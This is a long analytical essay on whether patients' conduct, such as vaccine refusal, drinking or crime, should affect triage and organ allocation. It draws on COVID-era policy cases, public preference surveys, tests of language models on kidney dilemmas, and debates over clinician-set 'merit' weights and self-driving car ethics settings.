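In the summer of 2021, North Texas was down to 62 staffed intensive care beds, according to FOX 4's *Vaccination status being considered for admittance at overwhelmed North Texas hospitals*. A regional task force of doctors, hospital staff, officials, faith leaders and disability advocates writes the guidelines for hospitals to follow if beds run out. In a leaked memo quoted by The Independent, its co-chair, Robert Fine, suggested to members that vaccination could count "as part of the physician's assessment of each individual's likelihood of survival".

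The memo acknowledged that many people were angry with the unvaccinated, but insisted that triage should depend on the chance of survival. In The Hastings Center's *Should Covid Vaccination Status Be Used to Make Triage Decisions?*, Voo Teck Chuan and four colleagues doubted that using vaccination status met that standard. There was good evidence that vaccines prevented critical illness, they wrote, but triage compares people who are already critically ill. A study of 2,080 hospital patients in India had found 30% lower odds of death among the vaccinated, but it didn't report whether vaccination still made a difference once a patient was critically ill.

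The draft also proposed allowances for people who were unvaccinated for reasons beyond their control, such as a disabled person whose carer had refused the vaccine. This is humane, but a patient's chance of surviving on a ventilator is the same whether she refused the vaccine or her carer did. As the Hastings essay notes, the draft made no similar allowance for patients who couldn't help having heart or lung disease. The allowance for a recent COVID-19 infection may have been medical, since infection gives some immunity. The others only make sense if unvaccinated people were to lose priority partly because they were to blame.

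Black Texans made up 12% of the population and 15% of COVID-19 cases but had received 9% of the vaccine doses. Some had poor access to vaccines, and some had reason to distrust the authorities. The task force's co-chair later suggested a further allowance for people from disadvantaged communities. Doctors with one free bed would then have had to decide whose refusal of the vaccine was excusable.

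Reciprocity is a better argument than blame. People who got vaccinated helped keep hospitals from filling up, so perhaps they should get priority when patients' claims are otherwise equal. Voo and colleagues take this argument seriously but reject it for two reasons. Unvaccinated people would see the reward as a punishment and might become more resistant to vaccination. Staff would also have to separate patients who couldn't get a vaccine, or had a good reason to go without, from those who simply refused.

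The proposal never became policy. D Magazine reported that task force chair Mark Casanova said the memo was for internal discussion only. The magazine also accused the newspaper that broke the story of sensationalism. The federal Office for Civil Rights had approved the region's guidelines that January, and a discriminatory change could have put that approval at risk. The North Texas Mass Critical Care Guideline Task Force's *Mass Critical Care Guideline for Adult Hospital and ICU Triage* (2023) describes its purpose as "clinically objective" and "non-discriminatory" triage.

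### Vaccination before a transplant

Transplant programmes that required COVID-19 vaccination had a stronger medical case. Recipients take drugs that suppress the immune system, which makes COVID-19 more dangerous and vaccination after surgery less effective. The Colorado hospital group UCHealth reported that 20% to 30% of unvaccinated recipients who caught the disease had died, according to Michigan Public (2021).

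Annette Lewis, a Canadian who would almost certainly die without a transplant, went to court to challenge a requirement that transplant candidates be vaccinated against Covid-19. She had reached the most urgent level of an Alberta waiting list and had accepted every other vaccine the programme asked for. When she refused the Covid-19 vaccine in November 2021, the programme decided to make her inactive on the list. It would restore her place if she changed her mind and was still medically eligible. Its doctors cited the risk to her, the danger to other transplant patients at the clinic, their duty to donors, and the shortage of organs that could also benefit vaccinated candidates.

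In *Lewis v Alberta Health Services* (2022), the Court of Appeal of Alberta held that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms didn't apply to the doctors' "quintessentially clinical" decisions, because the doctors were exercising clinical judgement, not carrying out government policy. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal in 2023.

The Alberta programme excused people with a proven medical reason not to be vaccinated. There is a medical explanation for this, though it looks like the Texan exception because a patient who can't have the vaccine is in as much danger from the virus as one who won't. Insisting on the vaccine can improve the refuser's prospects, but it would only harm a patient who reacts badly to it. The requirement also came when the patient could still comply, which a patient already on a ventilator in Dallas could not do.

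American hospitals never agreed on whether to require COVID vaccination for transplants. KFF Health News' *Organ Centers to Transplant Patients* reported that fewer than 7% of transplant programmes were making unvaccinated patients inactive on their waiting lists in April 2021. It also described a Colorado patient who hoped to move her care to Texas, where several hospitals had no such rule. By September 2024, University of Michigan Health (2024) was encouraging heart, liver, kidney and pancreas patients to get the vaccine but not requiring it. NHPR's *Dartmouth Health ends COVID vaccination requirement for kidney transplants* (2025) reported that the New Hampshire health system dropped its rule after the state attorney general's office intervened for a kidney patient. In May 2025 Texas legislators passed *An Act relating to prohibiting organ transplant recipient discrimination*, a bill to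 stop health care providers from refusing anyone a transplant "solely" because of vaccination status.

### Systems that refuse to count conduct

In its 2008 guidance on social value judgements, NICE told its committees to avoid denying care on the grounds that patients had, or might have, brought a condition on themselves. Committees could still consider the cause if it affected how well a treatment worked or whether the treatment was worth its cost. NICE replaced the guidance with a shorter set of principles in 2020.

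Sweden's parliament adopted a similar position in 1997. The first principle it set for priorities is human dignity, meaning everyone has equal value and the same right to care, whatever their personal characteristics or role in society. The government's bill ruled out giving people lower priority because of their lifestyle, but let doctors consider anything that would limit a particular patient's benefit from treatment. A surgeon may therefore ask a smoker to stop before an operation so that his wound heals, but may not give him lower priority because he smoked.

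In Norway, a series of official commissions developed criteria for setting priorities. In 2016 parliament endorsed three: expected benefit, resources needed and severity of the condition. Responsibility for illness isn't among them. Ole Frithjof Norheim, who with Cappelen had proposed taxing cigarettes instead of penalising smokers who fall ill, chaired the commission that reported in 2014.

Norwegian doctors' answers in the survey about livers suggest that clinicians still think about blame when official policy excludes it. Allowing doctors to consider benefit also gives them room to count blame, as it did for liver committees that judged a patient's "social support".

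According to the Hastings Center essay, most COVID-19 triage guidelines, perhaps all, ranked patients first by medical criteria. Some then gave extra points or priority in a tie to younger patients, people who had taken risks to help with the pandemic, or people who could save others once they recovered. A nurse might therefore win a tie because of what she had done, but the guidelines did not usually count bad behaviour against a patient.

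### Which rules lasted?

The cases only partly support the idea that rules about conduct stay in force when they are announced in advance, concern an act that someone can check, apply to everyone alike, and exclude emergencies.

| Rule | Known in advance | Checkable act | Same for everyone | Outside emergencies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: priority for donors | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | In use since 2012 |
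| Singapore: lower priority for objectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still in the statute |
| US: priority for living donors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the 2024 policy |
| Seattle: social worth | No | No | No | Yes | Ended when dialysis became available |
| England: limits on surgery | Seldom | Mostly | No, varied by area | Yes | Some remain |
| North Texas: vaccination in triage | No | Yes | No | No | Never adopted |
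| Vaccination before transplant | Yes | Yes | Within each programme | Yes | Upheld in Alberta, dropped by some US hospitals |

The three donor rules have all four features and have lasted, but each also rewards people for adding to the supply of the thing they now need, or penalises them for refusing to. That may matter more than the four features. The best test is the vaccination requirement for transplants, which had nearly all the features but did not add to the supply of organs. Several American hospitals dropped it or never adopted it. Part of the reason may be medical, since the virus had become less deadly for most people by 2024, but a prosecutor's office and a legislature also sided with patients who refused the vaccine. Smokers had no such allies, and the English limits have partly survived, although the limits varied by area and people seldom knew about them when they started smoking.

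A rule's survival is weak evidence that it is fair. The six-month rule lasted for decades on poor evidence, and a rule may also survive because the people it harms have little influence.

The evidence about emergencies is limited but more consistent. The North Texas task force dropped its idea within days of the leak. The Israeli Medical Association withdrew its clause on treating victims before attackers. Every rule in the table that lasted applies to patients waiting weeks or years for treatment, so there is time to check a record and correct a mistake.

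A triage aid could easily apply the American or Singaporean rule without an adjustable setting. It would look up a past donation or an objection in a register and add the number of points set by law. A control marked "high moral desert" is much closer to the Seattle committee's method, because patients wouldn't know in advance what counted, no register could confirm it, and the weight would depend on who was using the aid.

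## Do public moral judgements give a stable value for the setting?

American transplant rules give past living donors four extra points towards a kidney, but they don't set how many points a patient should lose for heavy drinking or for robbing a shop. A triage aid that weighed desert against urgency would need such a number, and one way to get it is to ask the public. Researchers have tried this mostly with kidneys, using a method called preference elicitation. They show people pairs of invented patients, ask which should get the only organ, and work out from the answers how much each fact about a patient counted.

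### From votes to weights

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, think people are better at naming the factors that matter than at saying how much each should weigh in a conflict. The usual alternative to asking people how much drinking should matter is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that uses their choices between pairs of patients. It gives each patient a score and assumes that the chance of someone choosing patient A over patient B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores.

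*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the model with 100 people who compare three patients, A, B and C, two at a time. Software finds the scores that best fit the votes. With A's score fixed at 1, B's is 0.57 and C's is 0.40.

| Pair | Votes for the first patient | Calculation | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
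| A or B | 63 of 100 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.57) | 64% |
| A or C | 72 of 100 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.40) | 71% |
| B or C | 58 of 100 | 0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 0.40) | 59% |

The predictions are slightly off because only two scores are free to vary and they have to fit three results.

### Public weights in a kidney exchange

In experiments in 2016 and 2017, Freedman and colleagues used the method to produce weights for a kidney exchange. An exchange helps patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. If a husband can't give a kidney to his wife and a sister can't give one to her brother, the husband may be able to donate to the brother and the sister to the wife. With many such pairs, an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the team wanted to use public opinion to break the ties.

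The team first asked 100 people online which facts about patients a policy should and should not take into account. The factors people most often said it should include were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Then 289 other people chose between eight invented patients, in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had either one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission.

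| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Light | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Light | Cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Light | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Light | Cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

These scores imply that about 70% of people would choose a young light drinker with a history of cancer over a young heavy drinker without one. About 60% would choose the young heavy drinker over a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank. Drinking therefore mattered more than a past cancer but somewhat less than a 40-year difference in age.

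The team then simulated five years of matching. The ordinary algorithm found a match for about 62% of pairs, whatever the patient's profile. With the public's weights as a tiebreaker, the total number of matches stayed about the same, but patients with the top profile got a match nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one. The change mostly affected pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. A heavy drinker whose blood type was easy to match had nearly the same chance of a match as before.

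When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with almost equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, the matches barely changed. A tiebreaker needs only a ranking, but an aid that weighed merit against urgency would also require a measure of how far apart the patients are. Bradley-Terry scores measure this poorly because they reflect how many people agree rather than how strongly they feel. If all 100 people in a survey thought the lighter drinker had a very slightly better claim, all 100 would choose him, and the model would give him an enormous lead. Freedman and colleagues make a similar point about their top two profiles, and they advised against using their weights in a real exchange.

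Researchers can better estimate how the public trades one factor against another by giving each factor its own weight. In this version of the model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is the sum of the differences between the two patients on each factor, each multiplied by that factor's weight. In an invented survey, the answers might fit a weight of −0.5 for each daily drink and +0.1 for each year of life that a transplant would add. A patient who had four more drinks a day than the other patient would then need 20 more years of added life to make up for it (4 × 0.5 = 20 × 0.1), or five years per daily drink. The public splits evenly at that ratio, but half the respondents might think drinking irrelevant and the other half might think it decisive, so the ratio could be one that none of them accepts.

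### What people are willing to count

Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, ran a pilot survey of 172 people in the UK. Participants wanted a committee or an AI allocating livers to consider urgency, the chance of survival, life years gained, age, quality of life and whether the patient would take medication. They also wanted past and future alcohol use to count. Most thought past crime, future crime and future contributions to society were irrelevant.

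If these answers are typical, the public would reject the desert setting that Hu and colleagues built, because it combines self-neglect with crime. These participants accepted something like responsibility for illness but rejected a general judgement of character. However, they answered questions about criminal records, not about a patient who had just shot the other, so their answers don't show whether they would treat a victim before her attacker.

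It is also unclear whether respondents treated past drinking as grounds for blame or as a sign of likely relapse. The survey listed future drinking separately, which suggests that past drinking mattered to them in itself, but someone trying to predict relapse could reasonably have ticked both.

Other surveys agree about drinking more than about crime. In preliminary work that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe, most people thought smoking, drug abuse and alcohol abuse should affect who gets a kidney, whether before or after the diagnosis. Nearly everyone wanted to leave out race, gender, religion and wealth. People were divided on violent crime, mental health and the patient's number of dependants. In Freedman and colleagues' open question, nine answers favoured counting a criminal record and four opposed it. The team suspected that many more people would have said yes if asked directly,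 since crime doesn't readily come to mind when people think about health policy. An official seeking public backing for a rule about crime could therefore probably get a different level of support by changing the form of the question.

Lok Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and two co-authors studied responsibility more closely in a chapter of the collection by Davies and colleagues. In their experiments, people seemed to care particularly about whether a patient gave up the unhealthy habit after his diagnosis, regardless of how responsible he was for it before. People also used different standards for blame and for allocation. Whether they blamed a patient for his illness depended most on what he knew about the risk, but whether they thought he should get the kidney depended on whether he could easily have found out.

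A count of past drinks would miss both of these distinctions. Two men who each had five drinks a day for twenty years would get the same penalty, even if one stopped on the day of his diagnosis and the other kept drinking. The public view that Chan and his co-authors found is closer to Savulescu's proposal to hold people responsible only after a fair warning and a chance to change.

### The same question, ten times

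Surveys usually ask each person each question once, but Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated the same kidney dilemmas in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of the patients and the facts. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, answers to three easy dilemmas were more than 99% consistent. In three dilemmas that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to every repeated dilemma. The smaller study, with 19 people, included patients' past drinking and serious crimes. In its one truly divisive dilemma, people departed from their usual answer about 10% of the time.

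Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these inconsistencies. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they wavered most when the two patients were nearly equal by the respondent's own standards. This makes it hard to get a number from the survey, because close cases are needed to work out how much of one consideration people would trade for another. Easy cases show only that a large amount of one outweighs a small amount of another.

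Boerstler and colleagues also built a separate statistical model of each person for each session. Models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since a perfectly consistent artificial rule scored about 89% on the same test. Even so, a person's answers on one day predicted their answers on another only slightly better than a stranger's answers did.

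How much this matters depends on whose values the aid is supposed to follow. In a large survey, random changes of mind mostly cancel out. If 60% of the public really favour one patient and everyone gives the wrong answer 14% of the time, the survey will show about 57% for that patient, which understates the majority but doesn't reverse it. But one of the dilemmas split 53% to 47%, and Boerstler and colleagues doubt that anyone can confidently name the public's choice when the split is that close. If the aid is matched to a single medic, there are no other people's answers to average out the changes. In the Moment's researchers wanted to copy individuals from a few dozen dilemmas or fewer, and a profile taken in one sitting might record how a medic felt that afternoon.

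In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. The patients differed on up to eight facts, including daily drinks and past violent crimes. On average, people changed their answer to the same dilemma between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on how many considerations conflicted. Models of the same person also became less alike as the days passed. For the least stable participants, a model's error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable ones, and it grew over time.

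Better measurement can't answer the question in their title. Suppose a woman counts heavy drinking against patients in her first session and ignores it in her fifth. She may have thought about addiction in between and decided that she had been unfair. Or she may have got tired of reading eight facts about every patient and started ignoring a few. An aid should follow her later answers if she changed her mind and her earlier ones if she got tired, but her clicks would be the same either way. Some participants did use fewer facts over time, while others seemed to vary at random.

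Interviews can help tell the two apart. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about their reasons. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six lacked confidence in some of their judgements, in some cases because they wanted to know more about the patients. Half used thresholds or otherwise gave a fact more weight at some levels than at others. For example, someone might ignore the difference between no drinks a day and one, but care a lot about the difference between three and four. A model with a fixed penalty per drink would misrepresent that person's judgements at both ends of the scale.

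### When people would rather toss a coin

Most of these surveys made people choose a patient. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, used 15 dilemmas about who should get a kidney. They made 60 people pick a patient and gave another 62 the option of deciding by coin toss. Those with the option chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%.

Some people who would rather not decide apparently lean towards the majority's choice when they have to choose, so researchers can't simply split their votes equally. Among the people in the first group who picked a patient, 11% chose the less popular patients. Splitting the remaining votes equally would have raised that share to about 23%. When the second group had to choose, the less popular patients got only about 17% of the votes.

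Drinking is the clearest example. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less. When they could toss a coin instead, most did. A forced-choice survey would therefore show near-unanimous support for penalising a fourth weekly drink, although most people thought the difference too small to decide who gets a kidney, or didn't want to decide themselves.

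The coin-toss option matters even more for a desert setting than for most others. A person who thinks patients' conduct should never affect their care can't honestly choose between two equally ill patients because one has a criminal record. Without an option like the coin, researchers record her refusal to judge as a judgement. Even with it, they still have to decide what to do with the answer. McElfresh and colleagues found that no single explanation of indecision fitted everyone. Some people tossed the coin when the patients seemed nearly equal, but others seemed to do so when both had strong claims.

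### Would a language model give the public's answer?

A developer might skip the survey and rely on what a language model has learned from human writing. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach by giving nine models from 2024 and 2025 dilemmas from the earlier kidney studies. When two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker.

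The models were less like people when these factors conflicted. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but many of the models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 70B, which the *ALIGN* team also tested for its triage aid, always chose the light drinker over the heavy one, whatever their age or health. A hospital that used such a model without any desert setting could end up with a strong preference against drinkers that nobody had chosen. Newer models may behave differently, so a hospital would have to test the one it planned to use.

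The models' answers also varied less than people's. Across 14 dilemmas, people chose against the majority's patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs. The models rarely chose to toss a coin when they had that option. Dickerson and colleagues think it is fair to compare one model with a crowd because a hospital would consult the same system every time.

Training on human answers helped up to a point. After the team trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions from the *Indecision Modeling* experiments, the best model predicted people's forced choices 77% of the time, up from 58%. The models also began to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

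### Should the majority decide?

Even a perfectly stable survey would show only what people think. One argument for acting on it is that the aid has to use somebody's values, and experts have no obvious right to use their own. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that hospital committees often have different values from the communities they serve, and that the public pays for public hospitals. Another reason is that people might donate fewer organs if they stopped trusting how hospitals allocated them.

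The Oxford pilot offers some support for this worry about trust, but not for a rule against drinkers. About 69% of participants found AI acceptable in liver allocation, and 73% said its use would not make them less likely to donate. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues conclude that this support would give the use of AI democratic legitimacy if larger studies confirmed it. But these answers are about the use of AI, and they don't show that participants would refuse to donate unless drinkers were given the lowest priority.

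Opponents can answer that the right to fair consideration for a scarce organ shouldn't depend on popularity. Heavy drinkers are a minority whom many people dislike, and a majority that lowers their priority gives up very little. Boerstler and colleagues note that their participants had no immediate stake in the decisions and that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently. The people most affected by a penalty for drinking would be a small part of any representative sample, and those already dying of liver failure would hardly appear in it.

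The Oxford answers show how a majority can be hard on a minority without meaning to be. Participants thought past drinking was relevant and social disadvantage was not. Applied strictly, these views would penalise a man for drinking while ignoring the poverty that helped cause it and kept him out of treatment. Even Moss and Siegler made an allowance for that. The participants may have meant only that poverty should not raise anyone's priority, but a programmer who turned their answers into weights would produce the harsher rule.

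Adding up the votes makes this worse. Boerstler and colleagues warn that it can dilute minority opinions when a population is divided. If 60% of people would rank a heavy drinker second for a kidney and 40% would rank him first, an aid that follows the majority always ranks him second, and the 40% have no influence. An aid could instead choose at random in proportion to the votes, which would give him the kidney four times in ten. But then two identical drinkers could get different answers on the same day for no reason other than the draw.

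People with something to gain may also slant their answers. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that stakeholders in organ allocation have conflicting aims, so the preferences they report may not be their real ethical priorities. It mentions a tentative survey that gave past living donors a weight of 13.9%. Despite its apparent precision, that figure could have been higher if an organisation of living donors had encouraged its members to take part, even if nobody's moral views had changed.

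Public opinion is therefore a better guide to which factors to exclude than to how much weight a factor should get. If nearly everyone agrees that religion should not affect who gets a kidney, a hospital has a good reason to exclude it and would lose trust if it didn't. A 60% majority for penalising drinkers is a much weaker reason to let a drinker die, particularly when many in that majority would have preferred a coin toss.

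### Correcting the public's mistakes

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that raw opinions are often mistaken, and they propose correcting them before anyone uses them. Their model is an argument by Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They want to predict what people would say about kidneys if they were informed, clear-headed and impartial, and call the result "artificial improved democracy". It would work roughly like this:

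1. Ask the public and experts which facts about patients should count and which should not.
2. Edit the list, check it with new participants, and build dilemmas in which the remaining facts conflict.
3. Train a model to predict each person's choices, and combine the models if a group needs a single answer.
4. Give some participants more information than others, or simpler dilemmas, and measure how their choices change.
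5. Adjust the model's predictions to remove the effects of ignorance, confusion and bias.

They claim only that the result would be evidence of the moral truth, and they don't want it to replace doctors. In their example, a hospital wakes a surgeon at three in the morning to choose between two patients. An AI trained on her earlier judgements could alert her if she would normally choose the other patient, so that she could stop and think. This use is more modest than a desert setting, and it copes better with unstable preferences because a disagreement between her current choice and her earlier judgements is a reason for her to reconsider rather than an error in the software.

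Correcting for ignorance is harder when the subject is blame. If researchers tell participants how addiction weakens self-control, many will probably become more lenient towards drinkers. If researchers instead tell them that treatment works for many people and that liver failure usually takes more than ten years to develop, some will probably become harsher. All of these statements may be accurate, so whoever writes the briefing can influence the corrected opinion. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's partial answer is that new information should count only if the participants themselves see it as relevant. That stops researchers from imposing their own standards, but participants can't ask for facts they don't know exist.

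There is also a technical objection, which they raise themselves. How much one moral consideration matters can depend on the others. Many people see having five children as a reason to give a parent the kidney, but a much weaker one if he has been convicted of child abuse. A model can learn some of these interactions, but it needs far more answers to do so, and each added fact multiplies the number of possible dilemmas.

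The correction for bias is simpler. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, suggest comparing what people say should count with what influences their choices. If participants say that race should be irrelevant but their choices favour one race, the researchers remove race from the model. This holds participants to their own standards and could protect some patients from prejudices that the participants would be ashamed of. It wouldn't help a heavy drinker, because most participants say openly that his drinking should count. The method cannot distinguish a considered moral view from a prejudice that participants have not yet come to reject.

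## Who should control a contested value: the clinician, the hospital or the public?

Even if researchers correct public opinion carefully, someone still has to set the weight that the triage aid gives to merit and take responsibility for the results. The clinician who uses the aid could do this, as could the hospital or armed service that employs her, a public authority such as a health ministry, or the developer. Patients have the most at stake, but they can't agree on a setting at the bedside because an attacker and his victim would want opposite ones.

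### The case for the clinician

Doctors disagree about rationing. Newdick, Sheehan and Dunn (2020), in *Tragic choices in intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe some who put their own patient first, others who want to save as many people as possible, and others who would go by order of arrival or favour care workers. The paper treats each as a reasonable view of a doctor's job. If so, a hospital that imposes one view overrules doctors who haven't made a mistake.

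Another argument for giving clinicians control is conscience. A medic who believes that a wounded shop clerk has a stronger claim to care than the robber who shot him may feel complicit if an aid puts the robber first. But conscience usually entitles people to refuse to take part in something, not to decide what happens to others. It gives a medic much stronger grounds for refusing to lower a patient's priority because of drinking than for insisting on lowering it. If she refused, the hospital could often pass the case to a colleague.

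There is a similar gap in DARPA's argument that a surgeon who is accountable for an aid should choose its values. A judge is accountable for her sentences even though other people wrote the law she applies, and a surgeon can be accountable in the same way for how she applies a rule.

Openness is a better argument for clinician control. If the aid shows a weight of 0.4 for merit, colleagues can see it and object. They can't see a default hidden in the software, and may not be able to infer it from the aid's behaviour. Chandak and colleagues found no sign that language models were less consistent on the dilemmas that split physicians, so a user couldn't tell from a model's consistency whether physicians would disagree about a case. But a hospital can provide this openness by displaying a weight that its staff can't change.

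### The order depends on who is on shift

In the earlier example of a thief and the helper who tried to stop him, the thief has the worse injuries and goes first until the weight on merit passes about 0.23. Suppose half of a hospital's clinicians set the weight at 0.1 and half set it at 0.4. At 0.1 the thief goes first, but at 0.4 the helper does, with a score of 0.76 to the thief's 0.54. With the same injuries, histories and software, the order of treatment would depend on which clinician was on shift.

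If a large staff is split evenly between the low and high settings, two clinicians picked at random would disagree about this pair half the time. There is a 25% chance that both use the low setting and a 25% chance that both use the high one, which leaves a 50% chance that they use different settings. If a share *p* of the staff uses the high setting, the chance of disagreement is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). Even if only one clinician in ten used it, two picked at random would disagree 18% of the time.

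The choice of setting would change the order of only some pairs of patients. When the helper has a merit of 1 and the thief a merit of 0, the two settings rank them differently only if the thief's urgency is higher by between 0.11 and 0.67. With a smaller gap both settings put the helper first, and with a larger one both put the thief first. The disputed range covers more than half of the possible gaps.

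Tossing a coin is a fair way to choose between patients when their claims are equal, but none of these clinicians thinks they are. Half think the thief's injuries decide the matter and half think the helper's conduct does, so comparing the rota to a lottery doesn't show that the rota is fair. People can also rig a rota, since an ambulance crew that knew a surgeon's views could drive to a different hospital.

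The patient may never learn that anyone made a moral judgement about him, because the aid puts "second" beside his name just as it would if it had ranked patients by blood pressure. A nurse who would challenge a surgeon for saying that thieves should wait may accept the same opinion when it appears as a score. Newdick and colleagues warn that a formula makes a hard choice seem manageable when it only "disguises the difficulty and hides it behind the algorithm". Printing the clinician's name and chosen weight beside the rank would help make the judgement visible, and might discourage some clinicians from using the setting.

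### Don't clinicians differ already?

Defenders of a personal setting can rightly point out that treatment already depends on who is on duty. In *Applying journey mapping and human-centered design to improve critical care delivery*, staff at a US veterans' hospital described intensive care admissions that varied with clinicians' preferences. Battisti and Camporesi (2023), in *Different emergency departments, different triage systems*, note that patients in Bristol and Leeds with the same condition may get different priorities because hospitals use different systems.

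But the American staff saw this as a fault and blamed the lack of explicit criteria. Battisti and Camporesi accept that some variation is inherent, since two nurses will sometimes rank the same patient differently, but they think hospitals could avoid some of the rest. Variation in the personal weight given to merit is avoidable. A second examination may settle a disagreement about how ill a patient is, but it can't settle whether merit should count for 0.1 or 0.4.

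Shared rules seem to reduce differences in triage decisions. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, a Dutch simulation, reports that triage teams gave partly different arguments but mostly ranked the cases in the same order. Some teams added considerations of their own, for example to avoid drawing lots. The criteria probably made agreement easier, because the patients most likely to survive intensive care also tend to be younger or to need shorter stays. Merit has no such link to prognosis, so a guideline that included it would probably produce less agreement.

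Newdick and colleagues ask for procedural consistency, which means that doctors consider the same things in much the same way, even if they sometimes reach different decisions. A merit setting that each clinician chooses doesn't meet even this standard, because a clinician who sets merit at zero and one who sets it at 0.4 aren't considering the same things. Newdick and colleagues respect doctors' differing views but conclude that decisions this grave can't rest with individual doctors alone.

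Software could also make the existing variation worse. A doctor who dislikes drinkers may let that sway her on a bad night and correct herself the next morning, but a setting would apply her view to every patient she ranks until she remembers to change it.

### Ethics settings in self-driving cars

People who write about self-driving cars have argued over a similar choice. In some crashes a car can't avoid hurting someone, and somebody has to decide in advance whom it will protect. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagined a dial that lets the passenger choose an altruistic, impartial or egoistic mode. In a finer-grained version, the passenger gives her own life a weight between 0 and 1, and a stranger's life gets the remainder.

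Suppose she gives her own life a weight of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a pedestrian. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The car multiplies each risk by its weight, gets 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for staying on course, and chooses the lower figure by swerving. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although with equal weights it would still swerve.

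Contissa and colleagues give a legal reason for letting the passenger of a self-driving car choose whom it protects. The law may excuse a driver who kills someone to save her own life, but it is doubtful that it would excuse a programmer who was in no danger and chose between two strangers. They also think many people would refuse to use a car that might sacrifice them. They quote Jason Millar, who thinks designers should try to leave such choices to the user.

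Gogoll and Müller argue instead for one mandatory setting. They think personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. For example, in an invented accident, a car must kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians, and a woman is equally likely to be any of the three. The table gives her chance of dying.

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
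|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 in 3 | Certain |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 2 in 3 |

Each person is safer in a car that protects her, whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses such a car, each person's risk is two in three instead of one in three. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to require every car to minimise harm.

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects letting either passengers or the state decide whom a car should sacrifice. Pedestrians haven't agreed to die for a passenger's safety, and he thinks a state that programmed cars to sacrifice some people for others would also be using those people merely as means, even if a majority supported it. He would build cars with no rule for choosing one life over another.

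Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) called for a strict ban on distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Past conduct isn't among the features it named. The same rule also forbids those who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who don't. This part resembles liability, but it concerns a person's role in traffic, and a car could follow it without judging anyone's character.

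### Where the comparison with cars fails

The passenger has a claim to set the knob because her own life may be in danger. When a car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, and the passenger is safe either way, Contissa and colleagues write that the knob's setting "does not matter" and that the car should minimise deaths. A clinician using a triage aid is nearly always in that position, because she is safe whichever patient is treated first. The argument for the knob therefore doesn't support letting her decide how much weight the aid gives to whether patients deserve care. A medic under fire, however, has much the same claim as the passenger to set how much her own safety counts.

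Gogoll and Müller's argument doesn't carry over either, because clinicians gain nothing by setting merit high and so have no reason to drift towards a selfish setting. The dilemma could return with affiliation focus, since two allied units that each treat their own wounded first may both lose soldiers whom triage by need would have saved.

A swerving car also kills someone who would otherwise have been safe. In triage, both patients already need help, and the clinician has to put one of them first. She can't follow Bracanović in refusing to choose, but she can leave merit out of the choice. She also can't ignore physical constitution, as the German rule requires cars to do, because prognosis depends on it.

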